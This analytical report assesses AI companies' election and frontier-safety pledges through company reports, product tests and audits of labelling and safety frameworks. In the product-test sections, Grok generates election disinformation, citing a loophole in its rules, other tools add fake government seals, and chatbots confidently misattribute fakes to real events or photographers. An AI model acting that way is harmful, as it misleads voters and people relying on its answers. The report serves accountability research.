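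Among the best grades, NetApp and Zefr account for only 16 of the 62 marked "not met". The other 46 went to companies that reported at least once but left a commitment out or offered nothing relevant to it. Selective reporting is therefore a more common problem in the final results than not reporting at all. It is also harder to spot, because readers can easily mistake a long letter about five commitments for a full account.

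### What a grade measures

Google's grades on the eighth commitment, public awareness, show how much a grade can depend on how a company describes its work. In its website update, Google mentioned supporting the Global Fact Check Fund and "media literacy efforts", which the Brennan Center graded "partial" because it found no specific actions. In its reply to Warner, which the Brennan Center graded "met", Google had described election information panels on several of its services, a €25 million investment in media literacy and its support for the same fund.

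Google's later grade was "partial" because it had written less about its work on public awareness, and nothing suggests that it did less of that work over the summer. The grade therefore depends on reporting as well as conduct, and keeping the best one prevents a short update from counting against a company that gave details elsewhere.

In January 2025, Google answered the Brennan Center's question about the accord by referring back to the website update. The graders marked this reply "met" on public awareness, although they had marked the update "partial" and the reply added nothing on that subject. The inconsistency doesn't affect Google's final result, since the Warner reply had already earned full marks.

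OpenAI's final result depended on a late report. Makanju (2024) replied to Warner for the company on 29 May 2024, and the Brennan Center graded that letter "not met" on assessing models because it found no mention of risk assessments or red-teaming. The website update got the same grade. In January 2025 OpenAI described its network of outside testers, including more than 70 experts who had helped assess GPT-4o, and the grade rose to "met". OpenAI had announced that testing in May 2024, so at least some of the work predated its letter to Warner. If the Brennan Center had not asked again, it would have recorded OpenAI as failing a commitment on which the company had done relevant work.

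The grades can also be too generous. Amazon and Inflection received two of the six "met" grades for assessing models, though their replies never mention elections. Amazon described tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for deceptive behaviour by models. Inflection described general testing for misuse and bias. These tests might have covered fake candidates, but the second commitment is specifically about deceptive election content, and neither company claimed to have looked for it. Inflection also received "partial" on technology, although it stated that it did not yet have a formal watermarking system.

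In other cases the graders required more than the accord does. The eighth commitment lists its examples as alternatives and ends with "or by otherwise supporting" organisations that respond to the risks. Taken literally, it would be met by the support for a fact-checking fund that Google briefly described. The Brennan Center required most of the examples, which is a reasonable test of a good report, but a company could fail that test and still have kept the commitment.

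A company's grade on provenance can depend heavily on how graders treat promises that don't apply to it. Wang and colleagues automatically gave Anthropic full marks because its flagship model made neither pictures nor sound. The Brennan Center gave Anthropic "partial" on a similar commitment, partly because the company had not mentioned any tools for identifying the origin of content. Neither grade is much evidence of Anthropic's conduct, so "not applicable" would have been better in both cases.

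Microsoft also gave two different sets of figures for its training sessions. According to the rating sheet, its website update listed 150 sessions for people in politics, with 4,700 participants. In a January 2025 email, it reported "hundreds of trainings" with "over three thousand participants". The two may count different things, but nobody reconciled them, since the Brennan Center accepted claims as reported.

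If everything the companies wrote is true and each "met" grade is deserved, signers kept at least 38% of the commitments that applied to them. The upper limit is close to 100%, because a grade of "partial" or "not met" doesn't show that a company broke its promise. The range is very wide even after three rounds of questions, and the evidence for the lower end is unverified.

### X and Stability AI

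The social network X and Stability AI, which makes image generators, sent replies that differed widely in quality, but their grades did not reflect the difference.

Fernández (2024) wrote to Warner on behalf of X on 7 June 2024, mostly about Community Notes, a feature that predates the accord and lets users add context to misleading posts. It had more than 500,000 contributors in 70 countries, and people had seen its notes over 9 billion times in the first four months of 2024. These figures cover notes on every subject, and Fernández gave none for AI fakes about elections. Even the notes attached to pictures and videos dealt with old war footage and video-game clips as well as deepfakes.

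X reported less on AI itself. Four months after signing, it said it was still "working on" a way for users to label their posts as AI-made and "exploring" ways to detect AI-made content. It assured Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, which the Brennan Center singled out as a claim with no mechanism behind it. X's only "met" was on addressing fakes, for its published rules against misleading media, which let it delete or label a post and suspend the account. It posted no update on the accord's website and sent the Brennan Center nothing, despite Yaccarino's promise of transparency.

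The Brennan Center also criticised Stability AI for citing its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, without describing what it contributed. The complaint is fair for the fifth commitment, but Stability AI's January 2025 reply was more specific than this example suggests. The company reported adding an explicit ban on disinformation to its rules for users two weeks after signing. It also reported building filters to catch prompts for deceptive election content, blocking users from uploading pictures of key politicians, and giving images of public figures a stylised look.

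An outsider could check several of these claims by opening an account and trying to upload a politician's photograph, but that test would not verify a statement that staff remain alert.

Stability AI's account has a more serious weakness. The company described its prompt filters and provenance data as features of its programming interface, the service through which customers send requests to models on the company's computers. But Stability AI also releases models that people can download, and requests to a downloaded copy don't pass through that service. The accord expressly covers open models, and the Brennan Center's graders noted that the company did not mention enforcement for downloadable products.

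X received one "met", four "partial" and three "not met", while Stability AI received one "met", six "partial" and one "not met". Stability AI's grades are better, but "partial" covers both a dated list of safeguards with a gap and a general description of an older feature.

### Did it matter, if no election was swung?

The Brennan Center raises the objection to its own exercise that no direct evidence shows AI-made disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. Warner (2026) conceded much the same two years later, writing to technology companies that the fake Biden calls and Russian attempts to smear a vice-presidential candidate had largely failed to meaningfully affect the elections.

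The uneventful year is good news and counts against the more alarming forecasts, but it doesn't show that the companies took the steps they promised. A signer could have ignored all eight commitments in a year when fakes persuaded few people, or kept all eight and still seen a fake tip a close race. The signers allowed for the second possibility by acknowledging in the accord that no combination of technical measures can fully remove the risk.

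The companies also cannot easily take credit for the outcome, because the fakes might have failed without their safeguards. The safeguards may have helped. OpenAI, for example, told the Brennan Center it had seen no US election-related influence operation attract viral engagement by using its models. It is also very hard to trace votes to a particular recording, so a lack of evidence that the fakes changed results does not show that they had no effect.

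The Brennan Center answers the objection by arguing that AI is already eroding the information people rely on, and that the tactics of 2024 are very likely just the beginning. This may be a good reason to want stronger promises next time, but neither the objection nor the answer is relevant to whether companies kept the promises they had made.

### After 2024

The commitments expired at the end of 2024, a few weeks before Germany voted in February 2025. Just Security reported that researchers had already found a Russian-linked network of websites carrying AI-made disinformation about that election. It called the accord an admirable start that lacked concrete benchmarks and urged companies to adopt something more lasting.

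In February 2025, the Munich Security Conference helped organise a roundtable on the accord's future with 25 representatives of technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. The same month, the Brennan Center published recommendations for any future accord, including a common fund to pay for independent audits. Neither appears to have led to a successor accord.

In March 2026, with US midterm elections approaching in November, Warner wrote to companies again, including some that had never signed the accord, such as Bluesky and Canva. He described the expired accord, the industry's provenance standard and a patchwork of state laws as "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media. His requests were much more specific than the accord's. He asked AI developers to attach provenance data to everything people make with their products, whereas the accord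 had asked only for work toward this "as appropriate". He also asked social networks to keep a public database of AI-made or manipulated media that broke their rules, and invited each company to commit publicly to these measures.

Individual companies then made separate plans. Bernard (2026) covered three of them that June in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Each company could now decide what to promise, and outsiders no longer had a single text to measure them all against.

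## Election fakes and missing labels: products tested in 2025 and 2026

The Brennan Center based its grades for the election accord on what signers wrote about themselves. A year after publishing the grades, it began testing the products.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, published a month after the accord, had done this much earlier. Its researchers put 40 requests to each of four image generators and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. Three of the four tools (ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio) came from companies that had just signed the accord. All the tools already had rules against using them to mislead people, according to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*, but the products often didn't follow those rules.

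### False claims in text

The Brennan Center ran its own tests from February to August 2026 and published the main results that August in *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Lawrence Norden, a co-author, explained the method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, about familiar false claims such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. They kept pressing, but none of the chatbots endorsed any of the claims.

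This surprised Norden, because earlier research had found that chatbots tend to end up agreeing with the person questioning them. But the rebuttals were often sloppy. One answer in three had a factual error, one in three had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these faults, so about one in six had both. Many of the broken links led to web pages that the federal government had taken down.

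Some of the errors were small. Claude rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. No state requires this, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

A test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, reached a similar result that June. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. A quarter of the questions contained a false or misleading claim. No model endorsed the claim in more than two of its 50 English answers to these questions (4%).

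The models did worse on the remaining questions, which were ordinary ones about how to vote. About 45% of the answers in Spanish and 29% of those in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

An AI model graded the answers to the misleading questions, and analysts checked 5% of those grades, about 30 of 600. The researchers tested five of the six models through developer interfaces. The apps that voters use may have additional election safeguards, so this only approximated a product test.

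Old conspiracy theories are an easy test for chatbots because many rebuttals already exist. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots again did well, although AI summaries at the top of search results warranted more caution.

AI tools can still repeat false claims that are new. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked fake video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. One case isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, but a test built on older claims could not have caught this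 failure.

The election accord did not cover written text, so none of these results, including the chatbots' best, measures whether companies followed through on it.

### Fake pictures, video and sound

The accord did cover realistic pictures, video and sound, and the Brennan Center's results for these were much worse. Every tool it tested produced convincing fakes. Ahmed's examples include a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. According to Norden, the tools often added details nobody had asked for, such as government seals, which made the fakes more believable.

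Most chatbots refused to help produce such material in bulk. The exception was xAI's Grok, and one of its answers included "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Norden guessed that this reflected xAI's published instructions for the model, which ban certain activities but don't mention election disinformation.

The finding that "every tool" failed is hard to interpret without a failure rate. Norden said in the interview that each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive files, which could describe a tool that almost always complies or one that usually refuses. Partial refusals make failures even harder to count, because some tools produced most of a scene but left out the incriminating detail, and testers then have to decide whether the result is still a fake.

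Results also depend on which of a company's products the testers choose. Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* describes Grok as "anything goes". ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half the figures, and the video app Sora was highly restrictive. OpenAI makes both, so a single grade for the company would have hidden a large difference.

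### What changed by October

In October 2026 the Brennan Center reran its spring tests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI showed real safety improvements. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, but it now consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI had also removed a difference between two versions of ChatGPT, one of which had been less strict about the same fake memo.

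Google and Meta were doing worse than before. Gemini had put a visible watermark on its pictures in the spring but no longer did. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

The evidence for the change at Meta is the weakest because it rests on a single picture, and image generators can respond differently to the same request. Suppose a tool refuses a request half the time. The chance that it refuses in April and complies in October is 0.5 × 0.5, or one in four, even if the company has changed nothing. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating each request several times in both rounds. ChatGPT's cartoons are better evidence of a real change because they appeared consistently across requests.

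### Chatbots as fake detectors

The Brennan Center's researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about pictures they had generated. Norden said the chatbots sometimes linked a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer.

Visible watermarks make a big difference to these results. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports a test in which NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, showed Sora videos to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the videos without a visible watermark as fake. When the watermark was intact, ChatGPT failed in 7.5% of cases and Grok in 30%, while Gemini made no mistakes. This makes Google's removal of the visible mark from Gemini's pictures more serious than it might seem.

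The chatbots also rarely warned users that they could not detect AI-made content. In NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT did so 2.5% of the time, Gemini 10% and Grok 13%.

A test that uses only fakes can miss the mistake of labelling real pictures as fake, because a tool that calls everything fake would get a perfect score. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five specialised detectors for NewsGuard and found that they labelled real pictures as AI-made about 13% of the time. One tool did so 40% of the time. Chatbots also have trouble with real pictures. According to RNZ (2025), the Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten news photographs, and none could correctly identify where the photographs came from. Such errors matter in an election because a candidate could use them to dismiss a genuine recording.

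### How a label gets attached and lost

Provenance data should make this guesswork unnecessary. Sora and Google's video generator Veo attach it in two forms, a visible watermark and invisible metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the video (as explained in The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025)). The main industry standard for the metadata is Content Credentials, which six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing in 2021. For a viewer on a social network to benefit from it, three things have to happen:

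1. The generator writes a digitally signed record into the file, naming the AI system that made it.
2. The social network reads the record when someone uploads the file.
3. The network shows viewers a label.

The signature reveals changes to the record but can't keep the record attached to the file, though companies often describe the record as tamperproof. Social networks usually convert uploads into a new, smaller file, and the record disappears unless they carry it over. A watermark hidden in the picture doesn't depend on metadata, but a security specialist told TechNewsWorld that resizing or re-encoding can weaken it.

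A network can also read the record without showing users anything. Andy Parsons, an Adobe director who has helped drive the standard, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read these records but sometimes use them only internally.

### Upload tests

Journalists can test labeling from the AI tool through to the platform by posting AI-made files and looking for labels. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube had any disclosure, and viewers had to open the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content".

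Not all eight platforms had promised to label such a video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI-made video, so their failures are the clearest. Meta's and Pinterest's promises to use the standard covered only pictures, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with it.

Indicator ran larger tests on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made pictures and videos, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

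Indicator published that audit in October 2025 and a second one in March 2026. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* covers the second, which used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Test | Material | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best |
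| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files, five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |

Indicator's choice of generators affects these figures much more than sampling error does. If the 516 posts were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. But IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's tools in the second audit, so all three would have scored 100% if Indicator had used only those tools.

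Files from Meta AI contributed to the low scores. Meta does not seem to have added Content Credentials to them, even though it sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. It used a different metadata tag, which Instagram recognised on some pictures that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. A missing label on YouTube can therefore be partly Meta's fault. To find out which company failed, a tester has to inspect the file before uploading it, as the Post's reporters did.

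These results look much worse than the 84% that Wang and colleagues gave companies with picture or sound generators for provenance, based on the companies' documents. That score mostly reflects what companies said about marking and detecting AI-made files, whereas the upload tests show how often a viewer would see a label. Both results can be right, but the upload tests are closer to measuring what the public needs.

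### A promise becomes a duty

On 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act turned some of these promises into legal duties. Companies must now put provenance data in the pictures they generate and give the public a free tool for detecting AI-made media. The law applies to AI providers accessible in the state with at least a million users, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Similar European rules began to apply the same day.

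The law goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, which called for detection tools but did not require companies to make them public, so a company could meet that part of the pledge with a tool only its own staff could use. The Washington Post found that OpenAI had such a tool for Sora videos in 2025.

There is no equivalent federal law. Earlier in 2026, Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* noted that neither chamber of Congress had considered rules for AI-made images outside the context of sexual abuse. State laws on election deepfakes vary widely. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counted 29 states with such laws in effect that August. Courts had permanently blocked those in California and Hawaii. The blocked California law was separate from the AI Transparency Act.

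Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 large providers soon after the new duties began. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of the providers, "in seeming contravention" of the law. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test picture from its own generator. Indicator published these results ten days after the law took effect, so some companies may just have been late to comply.

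The Brennan Center tested chatbots again after the law took effect and found that most still did not look for the labels (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). In August, Norden had described Gemini as the exception. It read the metadata, got better at recognising AI-made pictures, and advised users to check other sources.

A company can comply with the law even if its chatbot ignores labels. The law covers the marks on the company's own files and a detector for them, and doesn't require the chatbot to check every picture a user uploads. Norden also pointed out that companies may use marks that only their own tools can read, so ChatGPT might be unable to read a mark on a Gemini picture even if both companies had complied.

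Four of the five platforms improved between October 2025 and March 2026, before the law applied. David Evan Harris, who helped write the law, told Indicator that its second audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is too strong given the improvement, but we can't credit the commitments with all of it, because the companies knew by then that regulation was coming.

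### Which pledge were the companies breaking?

The election accord had expired more than a year before the Brennan Center began these tests, so a fake that Gemini produced in 2026 could not have breached it. Norden said the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent progress reports. In April 2026, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that platforms should renew their 2024 commitments, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

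The accord might not have covered some of the fakes even in 2024. A picture of an invented person stuffing a drop box could mislead voters, but it may fall outside the accord because it shows no candidate, official or other key figure. A fake executive order on mail voting probably falls within the accord, which covered false information about how to vote.

The tests also included tools from companies that never signed the accord, such as xAI, DeepSeek and Midjourney. Their results don't show whether signers kept their pledges, but they could serve as a comparison. Grok allowed more than ChatGPT in both the Tow Center and Brennan Center tests, though xAI and OpenAI differ in too many other ways to attribute that gap to the accord.

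The White House commitments fit the labelling tests better because they apply until regulation replaces them. The provenance commitment was therefore still in force when Indicator found that Meta AI's files lacked Content Credentials. This isn't a clear breach, though, because the commitment didn't name a standard and Meta was using another tag. The platforms' individual promises to label AI content are easier to check, and the upload tests show that all five platforms Indicator audited often failed to keep them.

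### The "backsliding" letter

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, Nextgov reported that senior Democrats in Congress who worked on intelligence and election oversight had warned technology companies about "backsliding" on election security. They wanted AI developers and social media companies to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

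The Brennan Center published its rerun two days later. The results support the charge against Google, which had removed a visible safeguard, and offer weaker support for the charge against Meta. They don't support it against OpenAI, whose image generator had become stricter. Indicator's March audit, the most recent comparison of labelling, found progress everywhere except on Instagram.

Companies were still under pressure to protect the election the day before the vote, according to *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation* (Dille, 2026). No collection of their replies to the lawmakers' October letter appears to be public. In 2024, Warner published the companies' answers twelve weeks after writing to them, so these replies may still appear.

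## The 2024 Seoul safety commitments, from deadline to practice

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments set a deadline for publishing, which the White House commitments and the election accord did not. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so anyone could check the most basic part of the pledge by looking for the document.

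The pledge came out of a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Four major developers agreed there to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported the following April that three of the four had not yet given that access. The public could not have observed this directly, because access was arranged privately between the companies and a government body.

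Sixteen companies signed the new pledge in Seoul in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

### What the text requires

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published has eight numbered commitments. The companies will:

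1. assess the risks of their models, including before release, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate";
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples;
3. describe how they will keep risks within those thresholds;
4. describe what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if they cannot bring the risk back down;
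5. keep investing in their ability to do these things;
6. adhere to the first five commitments, and assign staff and resources to them;
7. be open with the public about all this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
8. explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks of their models.

Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", in which a company takes a set action if a model reaches a set level of ability. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. The company's framework would then require stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

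The governments' text also states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But the commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Companies may also change their approach over time if they publish the changes and their reasons.

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that works on AI model safety, kept a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, the list had entries for 12 of the 20 signers. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung were borderline cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

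Counts of the signers that haven't published a document differ because of those two companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts it at six. The share of signers that published is therefore 60%, or 70% if both borderline documents count. This range is much narrower than the one for the election accord because the companies promised to publish a document, so any company without one has clearly broken its promise.

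METR's list doesn't show who met the deadline. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released the final version that August. The four late signers had little time to prepare a framework if they joined when the government announced them, but MiniMax and 01.AI still had none at the end of the year.

At least two of the six appear to have remained in breach in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no published framework. It also recommended that Mistral publish "a full safety framework", so Mistral may have published something less. There seems to be no later public check on the other four.

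Non-profits and researchers have done the checking on whether companies kept these commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments last updated the pledge's official page on 7 February 2025, to add the new signers. When Computer Weekly asked at the signing whether voluntary commitments were enough, a UK government spokesperson said the agreements "speak for themselves". It is unclear whether the 2026 summit in Delhi reviewed the earlier pledges.

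The pledge did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic had published its own in September 2023, and Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. The pledge is more likely to have made a difference at companies that had no framework when they signed, such as xAI.

### How good are the frameworks?

A watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), graded the original 16 signers nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Six original signers also had no suitable framework on METR's later list, so the Fs probably went to companies with nothing suitable to grade. The other four of the ten, which would include Meta and xAI, had presumably published frameworks with gaps. The group considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even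 at the companies that covered every part.

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI made the most detailed assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%.

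The benchmark was deliberately demanding. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. Some criteria also go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. For example, nine of the 12 companies scored 0% for having a process to discover unknown kinds of risk, but the pledge doesn't mention such a process.

The results on risk tolerance are more relevant to the pledge. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what they meant. It is hard to assess whether a model has breached such a threshold, although the Seoul text says this should be possible.

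For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table shows only the companies' grades for safety frameworks.

| Signer | Framework by late 2025? | SaferAI researchers' score | *AI Safety Index* grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
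| G42 | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | Not scored | D- |
| Mistral | No | Not scored | F |
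| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | Not scored | Not graded |
| IBM, Samsung | Borderline | Not scored | Not graded |

The companies' exact order depends on how much weight each topic gets. The SaferAI researchers gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Without governance, OpenAI would average about 33% and overtake Anthropic, at 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

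Zhipu's D- is also odd for a company with no published framework. The Future of Life Institute says the rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment. Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, got a D- for the same reason. These grades may be reasonable as judgements of safety, but they don't show that Zhipu failed to deliver the one document it had promised.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

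Neither scoring shows whether companies follow their frameworks or the rest of the pledge. The best-documented dispute about that concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the main events, drawn from TIME and from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a campaign group's account of the case:

- 25 March 2025: Google released the model to the public as "experimental", with no report on safety testing.
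- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that Google had run safety tests but would publish a model card only at the full launch.
- 9 April: Google did not answer a reporter's direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) had taken part.
- 16 April: Google published a model card, 22 days after the release. It covered safety tests briefly and did not mention outside testers.
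- 28 April: Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.
- 29 August: PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Fortune (2025) had reported in April that the document's absence appeared to breach both the White House and Seoul pledges. The August letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

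Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) quotes its statement that the model had undergone "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among the third-party testers, but said it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the March release.

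PauseAI argues that Google violated the "spirit" of the first commitment and "explicitly violated" the eighth. The first charge is weak, because that commitment requires companies to assess a model before deploying it, not to publish the results by then. Doshi said the tests were complete, and no public evidence contradicts her. The commitment also lets companies decide when outside evaluations are appropriate.

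The second criticism is much stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved in testing, "if at all", but for five months it didn't, even when a reporter asked, though one sentence would have been enough. The eighth commitment has no deadline, so Google could argue that its answer in August fulfilled it. But that would make the promise nearly useless, because people need to know who has tested a model while they are deciding whether to use it.

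Calling the model "experimental" was a poor excuse for the delay, because Google had made it available to all its hundreds of millions of free users within days of its release. The pledge doesn't define deployment, however, and the parliamentarians asked Google to define it as the point when the public can use a model. They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports.

Other signers have had similar disputes. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days late by the same measure. It published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. That argument is more convincing than Google's, since the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

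### Changing the framework

A company can also weaken its promises without breaking them, by rewriting its framework. If it promises outside testing in one version and removes the promise from the next, anyone who compares its later conduct with the new version will find no breach.

xAI made several changes of this kind between its February 2025 draft and the final version in August. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. The draft had also committed xAI to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but in the final version it only "may" do so. The final version left out specific capability thresholds too. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

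Google DeepMind's changes in 2025 were more mixed. Version 3.0 of its framework covered more risks, including manipulation and risks from models used only inside the company. But some of the old wording was easier to check. The previous version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI dangerously accelerating AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models.

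The SaferAI researchers found no clear justification for either company's weaker wording. They acknowledge that a company may simplify its public documents while improving its internal practices, but outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

Anthropic made a larger change to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and explained it at length. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

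Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. And for more powerful models, one company might be unable to achieve some of the necessary safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers.

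The company said that defining those future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it instead separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to grade its own progress towards public goals that it does not treat as "hard commitments".

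A company has a reasonable case for replacing a promise it expects to break with one it can keep, but the old promise was supposed to matter most when keeping it became difficult. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

The *AI Safety Index* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this retreat a "moving goalpost". In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time.

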